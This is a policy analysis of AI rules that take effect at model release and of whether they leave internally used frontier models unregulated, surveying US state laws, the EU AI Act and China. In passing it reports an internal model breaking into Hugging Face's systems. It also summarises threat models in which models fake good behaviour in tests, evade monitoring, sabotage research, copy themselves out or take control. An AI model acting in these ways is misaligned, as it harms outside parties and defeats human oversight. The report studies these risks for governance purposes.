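# Do AI rules triggered by release push frontier development out of public view?

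## Release, internal use and the point at which a rule begins to apply

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Governments in the United States and Europe have begun to place duties on these companies, such as assessing whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, publishing the results and reporting serious incidents. Many of the heaviest public duties take effect at release, when a company makes a model available to outsiders. The company can use a finished model internally for months before that. Some critics think this rewards companies for keeping their strongest models in-house. Others think that revenue, competition and safety worries determine release dates, and that the rules have little effect.

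The dispute has become more pressing because models now do serious work, and sometimes serious damage, before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which attributes the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". A duty that starts only at release does not apply to such a model.

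### One model, three possible starting dates

Suppose a company trains a model from autumn to January. Its staff use the model from February to write code, analyse experiments and help design the next model. Customers can buy it from June. Lawmakers could require the company to assess the model's risks during training, when staff start using it, or when it goes on sale.

| Period | What the company does | Duty starts with training | Duty starts with internal use | Duty starts with release |
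|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn to January | Trains and tests the model | Applies | Not yet | Not yet |
| February to May | Staff use the model for real work | Applies | Applies | Not yet |
| June onwards | Customers use it too | Applies | Applies | Applies |

The dispute is over the months from February to May. A release rule usually requires the assessment before the sale, so the company would do some of the work in spring. But the company sets the deadline by choosing the sale date, and it has no deadline if it never sells the model.

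California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, combined all three starting points. It would have required a safety protocol before training began, and a risk assessment before the developer either released the model or used it for a purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of it. For the model in the example, the assessment would have been due in February, four months before the first sale.

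The invented calendar is close to a real one. Anthropic put the first version of its model Claude Mythos into internal use on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 note from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public. Access to Mythos itself remained limited to a set of trusted organisations, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

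### What the terms mean

**Release**, or external deployment, means making a model available to people outside the company that built it, whether to everyone or to selected customers. Companies usually do this through an app, a website, a download or an API, which lets other firms' software call the model. The legal boundary can be different. The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission's examples of first making a model available include some uses in internal processes.

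A **limited release** gives a model only to chosen partners, as happened with Mythos. Because outsiders then have the model, a rule triggered by release can apply even though the public has no access. *Beware delaying public deployment* does not count a limited release as public deployment, and its author guesses that a limited release misses most of the benefits of public deployment.

**Internal deployment** means using a model for real work inside the company that built it, beyond testing it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that the system is already performing tasks and generating value, which separates it from a tool still under construction. The start of internal deployment is harder to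 date than a release because use spreads gradually. A few researchers try the model, then a team comes to depend on it, then most of the company does. The February date in the example is therefore a simplification.

A **trigger** is the event or measured level at which a legal duty begins to apply. A release trigger is the release of a model or its placement on a market. A **compute threshold** is a level of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which duties apply. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Laws often use a threshold to determine which models are covered and an event to determine when the company must act. A company can therefore stay outside a rule by keeping its model below the threshold or by delaying the event.

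Triggers can also be narrower than "any internal use". annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, points out that a compulsory waiting period could block external deployment, internal deployment or the training of later versions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a stronger one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the idea and wants the model to be in public use during the wait. Under Amodei's version, staff in the example could still use the January model for other work in February, but they could not use it to help design its successor until March or April.

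The **internal–public gap** is the difference between a company's best model in internal use and the best one the public can use. One can measure it in months or in capability. Patel observes that when progress speeds up, the same number of months represents a larger difference in ability. If a company's models gain one point a month on some capability index, a four-month gap equals four points. At three points a month, it equals twelve.

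Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* estimates the gap in capability from a chart of Anthropic's models made by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between late February and late September 2026, the gap averaged about 5 points on an index called AECI, or 5.4 points after allowing for the period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable. The estimate covers only one company and depends on how the chart dates the start of internal use. The chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Using the day the first team got access would give a larger gap.

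### Why laws tend to start at release

Release triggers come from product law, and they make sense for most products. When a factory sells kettles, the person a faulty one might burn is the buyer, and an inspector can get one from a shop to examine.

Kwon and Casper identify three assumptions that AI rules have inherited from this pattern: that development and deployment happen at separate times, that risk comes from external use, and that duties attach at market entry. All three are visible in European product rules. A UK government note on "placing on the market" locates that event after the manufacturing stage. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) tie a product's safety to the consumer's health under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, and national authorities check products on the market.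 Products that a manufacturer makes for its own use normally fall outside these rules. However, Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022), a law firm's commentary on the Commission's guide to product rules, highlights an example which suggests that supplying a product to one's own employees might count as placing it on the market.

Frontier models fit the first two assumptions badly. A model that helps design its successor is both a research project and a working tool, and the company can keep retraining it while staff use it. The risk also begins before customers have access. Kwon and Casper describe internal versions that run with fewer safeguards than the public ones, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. They also describe internal systems that can read private code or launch training runs. The Hugging Face break-in harmed an outside company that had not bought anything.

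The best reason for lawmakers to keep release as the trigger is that released models are visible. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals take it apart, whether or not its maker cooperates. Internal use produces none of this evidence, so a regulator with the power to demand documents may still not know that there is a model to ask about. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, a 2026 essay, proposes that companies share each model with rival laboratories as soon as they put it to internal use. But it concedes that checking compliance with any rule on internal models would take much more technical capacity than the US government now has. Lawmakers have therefore partly inherited the release trigger and partly chosen it, giving up coverage of a model's early months in return for a date that anyone can verify.

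### Three claims that often travel together

Complaints about release triggers tend to mix three claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The incentive claim is that rules cause companies to hold models back. In the example, a company that would have started selling in April waits until June, or never sells, because selling would trigger duties.

The coverage claim is that rules triggered by release miss models that companies hold back for reasons unrelated to the rules. Here the company would have held its model back until June under any law, and no duty applied to it before then.

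The harm claim is that one or both of these outcomes leave people worse off.

Kwon and Casper make the first two claims together. They document the coverage claim provision by provision across American and European rules. They infer the incentive claim from competition, arguing that companies that gain an advantage from internal AI will act to keep it, and so the most capable systems "may remain internal". That may well be right, but a close reading of statutes cannot establish it.

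*Beware delaying public deployment* mixes causes in another way. Its list of things that have delayed or could delay public deployment includes Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold Mythos, US government restrictions on Fable and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the EU's AI Act, a California statute and a proposal for legal liability. This is reasonable in an argument about harm, since a wide gap has much the same effects whoever caused it. But a legislator deciding whether to amend a statute needs to know which delays that statute caused. Repealing the California law, for example, would not have brought Mythos to the public if Anthropic was withholding it by choice.

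The coverage claim is the easiest to check, by reading the law and finding out what companies use internally. Testing the incentive claim requires knowing when a company would have released its model without the rule, which nobody can observe. A long delay before release is weak evidence, because companies have many other reasons to wait. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, mention months of safety testing and refinement, and the wish to deny competitors a tool that speeds up research. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies fear some unreleased models are too dangerous to release.

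One way around this problem is to compare release dates across markets. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* does this for 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, using the American release date as the baseline. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, which suggests that rules can affect release dates. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the cases, but its provisions on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and nobody could yet enforce them. The method also cannot detect a model that a company keeps from everyone, because it only detects models that reach Americans before Europeans.

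Whether the harm claim holds depends on where the danger lies. If a model is dangerous mainly because outsiders could misuse it, a rule that keeps it inside the company reduces the danger, and a supporter of the rule can accept the incentive claim. The same rule looks counterproductive if the danger lies in what the company does with the model, or in how much power it gains without outside scrutiny. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively takes the second view, while granting that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants safeguards for both public releases and risky internal uses, a position that does not depend on the incentive claim.

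### Mechanical delay and strategic avoidance

**Mechanical delay** is the time a rule adds before release even when the company isn't trying to avoid the rule. One example is the American review scheme of August 2026, under which developers can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). If the company in the example had planned to start selling on 2 May and had submitted its model that day, a full 30-day review would have moved the sale to 1 June.

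How much such a review widens the gap depends on when the company submits its model and how much its staff can use the model during the review. A company that submits its model while still building the product around it might lose no time. But officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, which leaves less time for the review to overlap with product work. Nolan also cites a report that employees would have only limited access to a model during its review. The review would then restrict internal use as well as delay release, and the gap might hardly widen.

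Outright bans work in a similar way, even when they come after release. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred non-US citizens from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship, so it went further than the order required and suspended access for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

**Strategic avoidance** is a change in what a company does, what it reports or how it labels its activities, made to stay outside a rule. The company in the example might keep its model in-house until December to avoid publishing a risk report, or sell a weaker model and keep the strong one for its staff. It might also describe four months of daily use as "testing", or stop training just short of a compute threshold. Holding back a finished model costs the company its sales, while relabelling costs almost nothing, so avoidance could well affect how a company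 describes its work before it affects release dates. Whether the expensive kinds of avoidance are ever worthwhile depends on how sharply costs jump when the rule begins to apply.

An outsider can't tell whether a sale in June instead of May reflects mechanical delay or avoidance, but the two should produce different patterns. Mechanical delay lasts roughly as long as the procedure that causes it and affects every company that goes through that procedure. Avoidance can last longer. It should cluster near the trigger, in models just under a threshold or in suspiciously long periods of "testing", and be most common where a company has most to lose by crossing. A government can reduce mechanical delay by hiring more reviewers or letting companies submit earlier. Faster review does little about a company that doesn't want to enter the process, so to address avoidance lawmakers have to move the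 trigger or change the consequences of crossing it.

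## What current AI rules attach to release and what they attach to internal use

As of December 2026, no law in California, New York, Illinois, the European Union or China clearly obliges a company to publish a risk assessment of a model that only its own staff use. The three American states regulate internal use, but companies make most of the required disclosures about it to officials in confidence. Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use is unsettled. China's main measures on generative AI exempt internal use.

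### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, has the full text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a "frontier developer" and has a few duties, with many more for a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

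The revenue test partly depends on release, because AI companies earn most of their money by selling access to models. A laboratory that trained a huge model but sold nothing and relied on investors' money would not count as large, so it would not have to report to the state on its internal use.

Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other ...". Use by the company's own staff does not count, however heavy, and neither does giving the model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. In the earlier example, a company's staff start using a model in February and the company sells it from June. Lending the model to an outside testing group in March would not be deployment. Letting ten banks use it in April to find security flaws in their own software would be, even though the public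 still has no access. If a bank also reports the model's faults to the company, the case is harder and depends on the "primary purpose" of the arrangement.

Deployment triggers the act's main public duty, which is to publish a transparency report before or when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer need only list its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons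 of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

SB 53's reporting requirement adds little work to a release. A company can put the required information in the system card or model card that developers commonly publish at launch. The act imposes no waiting period and requires no approval, and companies can redact trade secrets. If SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep models in-house, it is probably what a report would reveal to rivals and critics rather than the work of writing one.

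Other duties apply whether or not a company releases anything. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It also has to cover the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the framework describes the company's general approach, so readers can learn how the company would assess an internal model without learning that one exists.

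Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. In the example, officials would probably receive something about the model in spring, and the public would receive its report in June. If the company never sold the model, the public would receive nothing.

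Kwon and Casper point out two weaknesses in this arrangement. The state gets summaries without the underlying test data, and the act gives it no independent way to check them. A quarterly schedule is also too slow for a model that keeps changing. They describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, even though the company considered each change too small to report. The duty also covers only the assessments a company has made, so what officials learn depends on how much assessment the company's own framework commits it to.

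SB 53 also requires the framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The act does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper call the word a key trigger and note that it could refer to the length or volume of use, how deeply staff integrate the model into their work, or how much they rely on its outputs. The word is vague, as they say, but it matters less than they suggest because it appears only once, in the list of topics for the framework, and the quarterly summaries cover internal use of any extent. In practice, the company writing the framework decides what "extensively" means. A company that defined it as use by most of its staff could let a small research team rely on a model for months before this review.

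Incident reporting does not depend on release either. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The reporting form records whether the incident involved internal use. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals each year.

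However, the definition of an incident is narrow. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. If an internal model breaks into another company's systems, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the break-in is reportable only if it injures someone, causes catastrophic harm, or involves the model deceiving its own developer to evade monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk.

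Two other provisions may matter more for unreleased models. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the act. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who only uses the internal model may not be protected. Only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers.

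### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and a weaker, rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the rewrite removed the requirement for an annual independent audit and the rule prohibiting a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

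The deployment ban would have made it illegal for a company to sell a dangerous model, but would not itself have stopped staff from using it. Without the ban, the RAISE Act requires essentially the same public report at release as California does.

The rewrite also changed which companies count as large. Originally, a company qualified if it spent more than $5 million on computing power for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, so a laboratory with no customers could have qualified. The new test is California's $500 million in revenue, which such a laboratory would not meet.

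New York's most useful addition for internal models is registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. Because the rule covers development, the duty can begin during training. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It does not list the company's models, so the regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, will know which companies to question but not what they have built.

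The office will have somewhat more power than its Californian counterpart. It can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. A company that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it can set a reasonable schedule itself. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. This deadline is shorter than California's, but the definition of an incident is the same. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

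The RAISE Act is weaker than SB 53 in two ways. The rewrite deleted its whistleblower section, and the act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company could try to keep an internal model outside the act by training and using it only in other states, but the act would apply if the company sold the model to New Yorkers.

Illinois went further with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start in January 2028. The act uses the same compute and revenue tests as California's law, and release again triggers a transparency report. Its exception to the definition of "deploy" is slightly wider because it also covers giving a third party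 access mainly for "researching" the model. The act also includes the 72-hour deadline, and its whistleblower protections are close to California's.

The audit is new among American state laws. Each year a large developer must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance with the act's section on the framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary. The company must publish a redacted version of the report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. From 2028, an outsider will be able to check whether a company handles its unreleased models as its framework promises, which partly fills the verification gap that Kwon and Casper found in the earlier laws. But the auditor will judge compliance with the company's own framework, so a company that promises little will find it easier to pass.

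The text is still written on the assumption that models reach customers. A developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed plus 5 years". It is unclear how to calculate that period for a company that has never released its models.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained network, and a system adds the interface, tools and permissions that let people use it. Two terms from product law determine when the Act applies.

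**Placing on the market** means supplying a system or general-purpose model for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. **Putting into service** means supplying an AI system for its first use, either directly to the organisation that will deploy it or for the supplier's "own use in the Union".

The Act covers AI systems when a provider either places them on the market or puts them into service. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market. This difference matters because the Act's duties on frontier developers are in its rules for models. A provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The heaviest duties on systems apply to listed high-risk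 uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI research is not on that list. So even if an internal coding assistant is a covered system, the Act would add few duties unless the model inside it also counted as placed on the market.

#### Four ways to bring internal use within the Act

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes four readings of Article 2 under which the Act would cover internal use. Suppose the company in the example runs its model in California and has an office in Dublin.

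On the simplest reading, if engineers in Dublin start using the system in February, the company has supplied it for its own use in the EU and so has put it into service. The definition of putting into service includes the words "own use" and does not require an outside customer. However, it applies to systems and does not directly cover models.

Under a bolder reading, which would cover models directly, the same February event counts as placing on the market. The Commission's guide to product rules describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 regulation on deforestation-free products expressly includes use in the trader's own business. Supplying staff with a tool for their work might then qualify. Pistillo concedes that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and would leave little difference between that and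 "putting into service".

The company might also be a "deployer" located in the EU. The Act defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system under their authority, with no exception for organisations that use their own systems. The definition would cover the Dublin staff even if the developer were established elsewhere.

Finally, the Act applies to foreign providers and deployers when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The company might therefore come within scope if the model ran experiments in California and the company sent the results to staff in Dublin for use in their work, even if nobody there could access the model.

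All of these readings require a link to the EU, so a company could avoid being covered under any of them by restricting both the model and its output to staff outside the EU. That would probably be a much smaller loss for an American laboratory than giving up European customers.

#### The objections

The most direct objection is that Article 2(1)(a) leaves out putting a general-purpose model into service. Article 3(63) supports this objection, because its definition of such models excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

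Pistillo answers with Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. Courts can use recitals to interpret an EU law's articles but not to override them. Under Recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff usually use a model through a system with access to code, data and computers, so most serious internal use would qualify. Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be perverse, because the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but miss those built on the most powerful general ones. That argument has some force, but legislators may have meant the model rules to be a lighter regime, as Pistillo acknowledges.

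The best argument against him is probably in the same recital, which states that the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. "In any case" suggests that the exception applies even when a company has built the model into a working system.

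The scope of the exception then depends largely on what "essential" means. It is hard to argue that a model that maintains the software behind a company's public chatbot is inessential to its products. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei's 2025 statement that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. Companies that work this way would struggle to claim that all their internal use falls within the exception. They could more easily claim it for a model that only helps to design a successor, since the current product doesn't depend on that model, although the successor may itself become a product within a year.

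The Commission leans somewhat towards covering internal use. Its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list use in internal processes as an example of placing on the market, as Pistillo notes. The guidelines indicate how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the EU's courts can settle what the Act means. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which Parliament and member governments took up in 2026. The package mainly concerned the timetable and administration of the rules, especially those for high-risk systems. The Commission's proposal did not change the definitions of placing on the market and putting into service.

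#### The research exemptions

Two other provisions might exempt internal models from the Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. If internal deployment counts as putting into service, this exemption ends when staff start using the system for real work. In the example, the exemption would then cover the autumn and January, but not February to May. If only a sale counts, the exemption covers the whole period.

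Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company has "specifically developed" and deployed for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A company might argue that a model used only for AI research fits this description. Pistillo replies that Recital 25 separates scientific research from product-oriented research, and borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH limits scientific research to work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and puts developing a product or scaling up its manufacture in a separate category. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be exempt, but using a frontier model to improve the training of the next commercial one would not.

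The analogy is helpful but shaky. Pistillo admits that some pure science is enormous, citing the Large Hadron Collider. The EU's data protection law also defines scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. The words "specifically developed" and "sole purpose" are a firmer obstacle for companies. A general-purpose model that staff use for research and for customer software fails both tests, however "scientific" is defined.

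The case for coverage is strongest when staff in the EU use a model for work that the company's products depend on, and weakest for a research model that the company confines to its American offices.

#### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, lets developers show how they comply with the Act's rules for models. Signatories agree to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model reaches the market, and to develop, sell or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Some duties therefore begin well before the sale of a model intended for European customers.

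The most detailed document, the Safety and Security Model Report, comes later. Kwon and Casper note that signatories owe it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, only when they place the model on the market. The report contains the evaluation results and describes the model's capabilities. It must also explain how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. In the example, the AI Office would learn in June how the company had been using the model since February. If the company never placed the model on the market, and its internal use did not count as placement, it would not owe a Model Report.

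Before that point, officials mainly have the company's Safety and Security Framework, which describes its procedures in general terms, and any reports of serious incidents. Kwon and Casper treat incident reporting as applying to models that a company never releases. But the Code covers only models that fall within the Act, so whether incident reporting applies to a purely internal model also depends on how the dispute over the Act's scope is resolved.

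### Federal review and a federal bill

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave federal agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary pre-release review mentioned earlier, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

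The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The agencies also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold is therefore based on hacking ability rather than on training compute, which the state laws use. A model that was outstanding at AI research but ordinary at hacking could fall below it.

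The government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, who get early access to help protect critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. Because the government's access comes first, it can delay a limited release to partners as well as a public release, but a company that plans neither has no release to delay.

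Companies can also decline the review. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for developing or distributing models. On paper, a company that dislikes the review can release its model without it, so it doesn't need to keep the model internal to avoid the review. Informal government pressure may make that harder in practice.

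The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. The programme would be compulsory for developers of advanced systems for use in interstate or foreign commerce. They would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy a system without complying. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

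Kwon and Casper find a mismatch between these two duties. The duty to take part arguably covers a company that builds a system purely for its own research. But the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so the deployment ban would not penalize a company that keeps the system in its custody. The department would also have to know whom to ask, which is hard when a model is never on sale. A register like New York's would identify the companies but not their models.

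### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, distinguish most explicitly between public release and internal use. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service to the public there.

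China's measures require providers whose public services could shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Neither requirement applies to a company that uses a model only among its own staff. This exemption appears wider than the gap in California's rules, because China's test is whether the service reaches the public, while in California giving a model to a single outside business can count as deployment. China's test fits measures that mostly address what the public reads and sees, but it leaves the risks of internal AI research to other rules.

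### Duty by duty

In the table, a model counts as unreleased if only the developer's staff use it. The state duties marked "large" apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Rule and duty | Trigger | Who sees the result | Does an unreleased model escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework (large) | Company meets the compute and revenue tests | Public | No, but the framework need not mention the model |
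| California: transparency report | Release to a third party | Public | Yes |
| California: internal-use summaries (large) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | State officials | No |
| California: incident reports | A critical safety incident | State officials; the public sees yearly totals | No |
| New York, from 2027: disclosure statement (large) | Developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | Regulator; the public sees a list of companies | No, if the model has a link to New York, but the statement does not list models |
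| New York, from 2027: transparency report | Release to a third party | Public | Yes |
| New York, from 2027: internal-use summaries (large) and 72-hour incident reports | Schedule agreed with the regulator; a critical safety incident | Regulator | No, if the model has a link to New York |
| Illinois, from 2027: transparency report | Release to a third party | Public | Yes |
| Illinois, from 2027: internal-use summaries (large) and 72-hour incident reports | Regular schedule; a critical safety incident | State officials | No |
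| Illinois, from 2028: framework and annual audit (large) | Company meets the compute and revenue tests | Auditor and state officials; the public sees the framework and a redacted audit report | No |
| EU Code of Practice: Model Report | Placing the model on the market | AI Office | Yes, unless internal use counts as placement |
| EU AI Act: risk assessment and incident reports for models with systemic risk | Model falls within the Act | Mainly the AI Office | Disputed |
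| US executive order: government access for up to 30 days | Planned release of a covered model; voluntary | Federal agencies | Yes |
| US risk evaluation bill: code, data and weights | Official request to a covered developer | Department of Energy | Arguably not in law, but probably in practice |
| US risk evaluation bill: ban on deployment without compliance | Release outside the developer's custody | Department of Energy | Yes |
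| China: security assessment and algorithm filing | Offering certain services to the public in mainland China | Chinese authorities | Yes |

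## The case that release triggers keep stronger models inside companies

Critics of release triggers argue that they delay the sale of a model but not the company's own work with it. The AI Futures Project's note, *Beware delaying public deployment*, develops this argument most fully. Its author mainly worries that an AI system, or a few people controlling one, could seize power over everyone else. Readers who find that far-fetched can still accept the parts of the argument that are only about who knows what a model can do and who gets to use it.

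### How one model shapes the next

The note describes a cycle in which a company uses a new model internally, either to help staff with AI research or to do the research itself. That work produces a stronger model, which the company releases. If the stronger model is both able and inclined to take control, it does so once it is widely available. If not, the company uses it for research and the cycle repeats.

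Although the disaster in this account follows a release, the author thinks a safety check just before release would usually come too late. The model that did the research will have determined its successor's goals, so a hidden flaw could pass to the successor months before anyone tests it for release. Stopping the release would also be hard by then. A model capable of taking control might fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to withhold it, or escape. Thieves might copy it, and competition would push the company to sell something so useful.

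The author illustrates the timing with *AI 2027*, the group's fictional scenario. In late 2027, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds a successor whose goals differ from those its makers intended. By December, company and government leaders defer to the successor. Humanity dies out in 2030, long after anyone could have stopped it.

Delaying release also has drawbacks. While a company holds its best model back, the public and lawmakers judge AI by weaker ones, and power concentrates in the company with the strongest model. Outside researchers can't study the model or use it for safety work. The author therefore recommends against delaying public deployment unless companies also slow development and internal deployment.

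The argument depends heavily on how much of the research AI does without close supervision. A model that writes code for people to check has fewer chances to shape its successor's goals than one that runs the whole project. The author seems to recognise this, suggesting in a footnote that companies should release models publicly before using them for research, but mainly when the models can nearly or fully automate that research.

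### The laws and actions the author names

The note lists the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, along with the decisions to withhold or restrict Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. The author also includes a proposal to make developers liable for substantial harm, which could delay releases without affecting internal use, assuming internal use causes no direct harm. The attack on Hugging Face weakens that assumption, since a liability law could in principle let the victim of such an attack sue.

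The author suspects that policies of this kind do more harm than good, but is "far from confident". One reason for doubt is that rivals can use a released model for their own AI research or train their models on its outputs, which the author calls plausibly the biggest downside of public deployment. The author also concedes that delaying releases might be a useful political step towards delaying internal use.

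### Dangers that begin before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, METR argues that a powerful AI model puts outsiders at risk as soon as a company has it. Someone may steal the weights, an employee may secretly misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself off the company's computers. This criticism of release checks does not rely on the AI Futures cycle.

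A company can largely end the risks from a model's use by withdrawing it from customers or telling staff to stop using it. The risk of theft is harder to end because the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist.

METR also argues that people are safer when they know what unreleased models can do. Its example is an image generator that can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. People who know about it can be suspicious of a shocking photograph, so they are harder to fool. However, METR grants that hiding a model's existence offers some protection against thieves, and that testing before release prevents many harms and is probably necessary. Its argument supports adding earlier checks but not dropping the ones at release.

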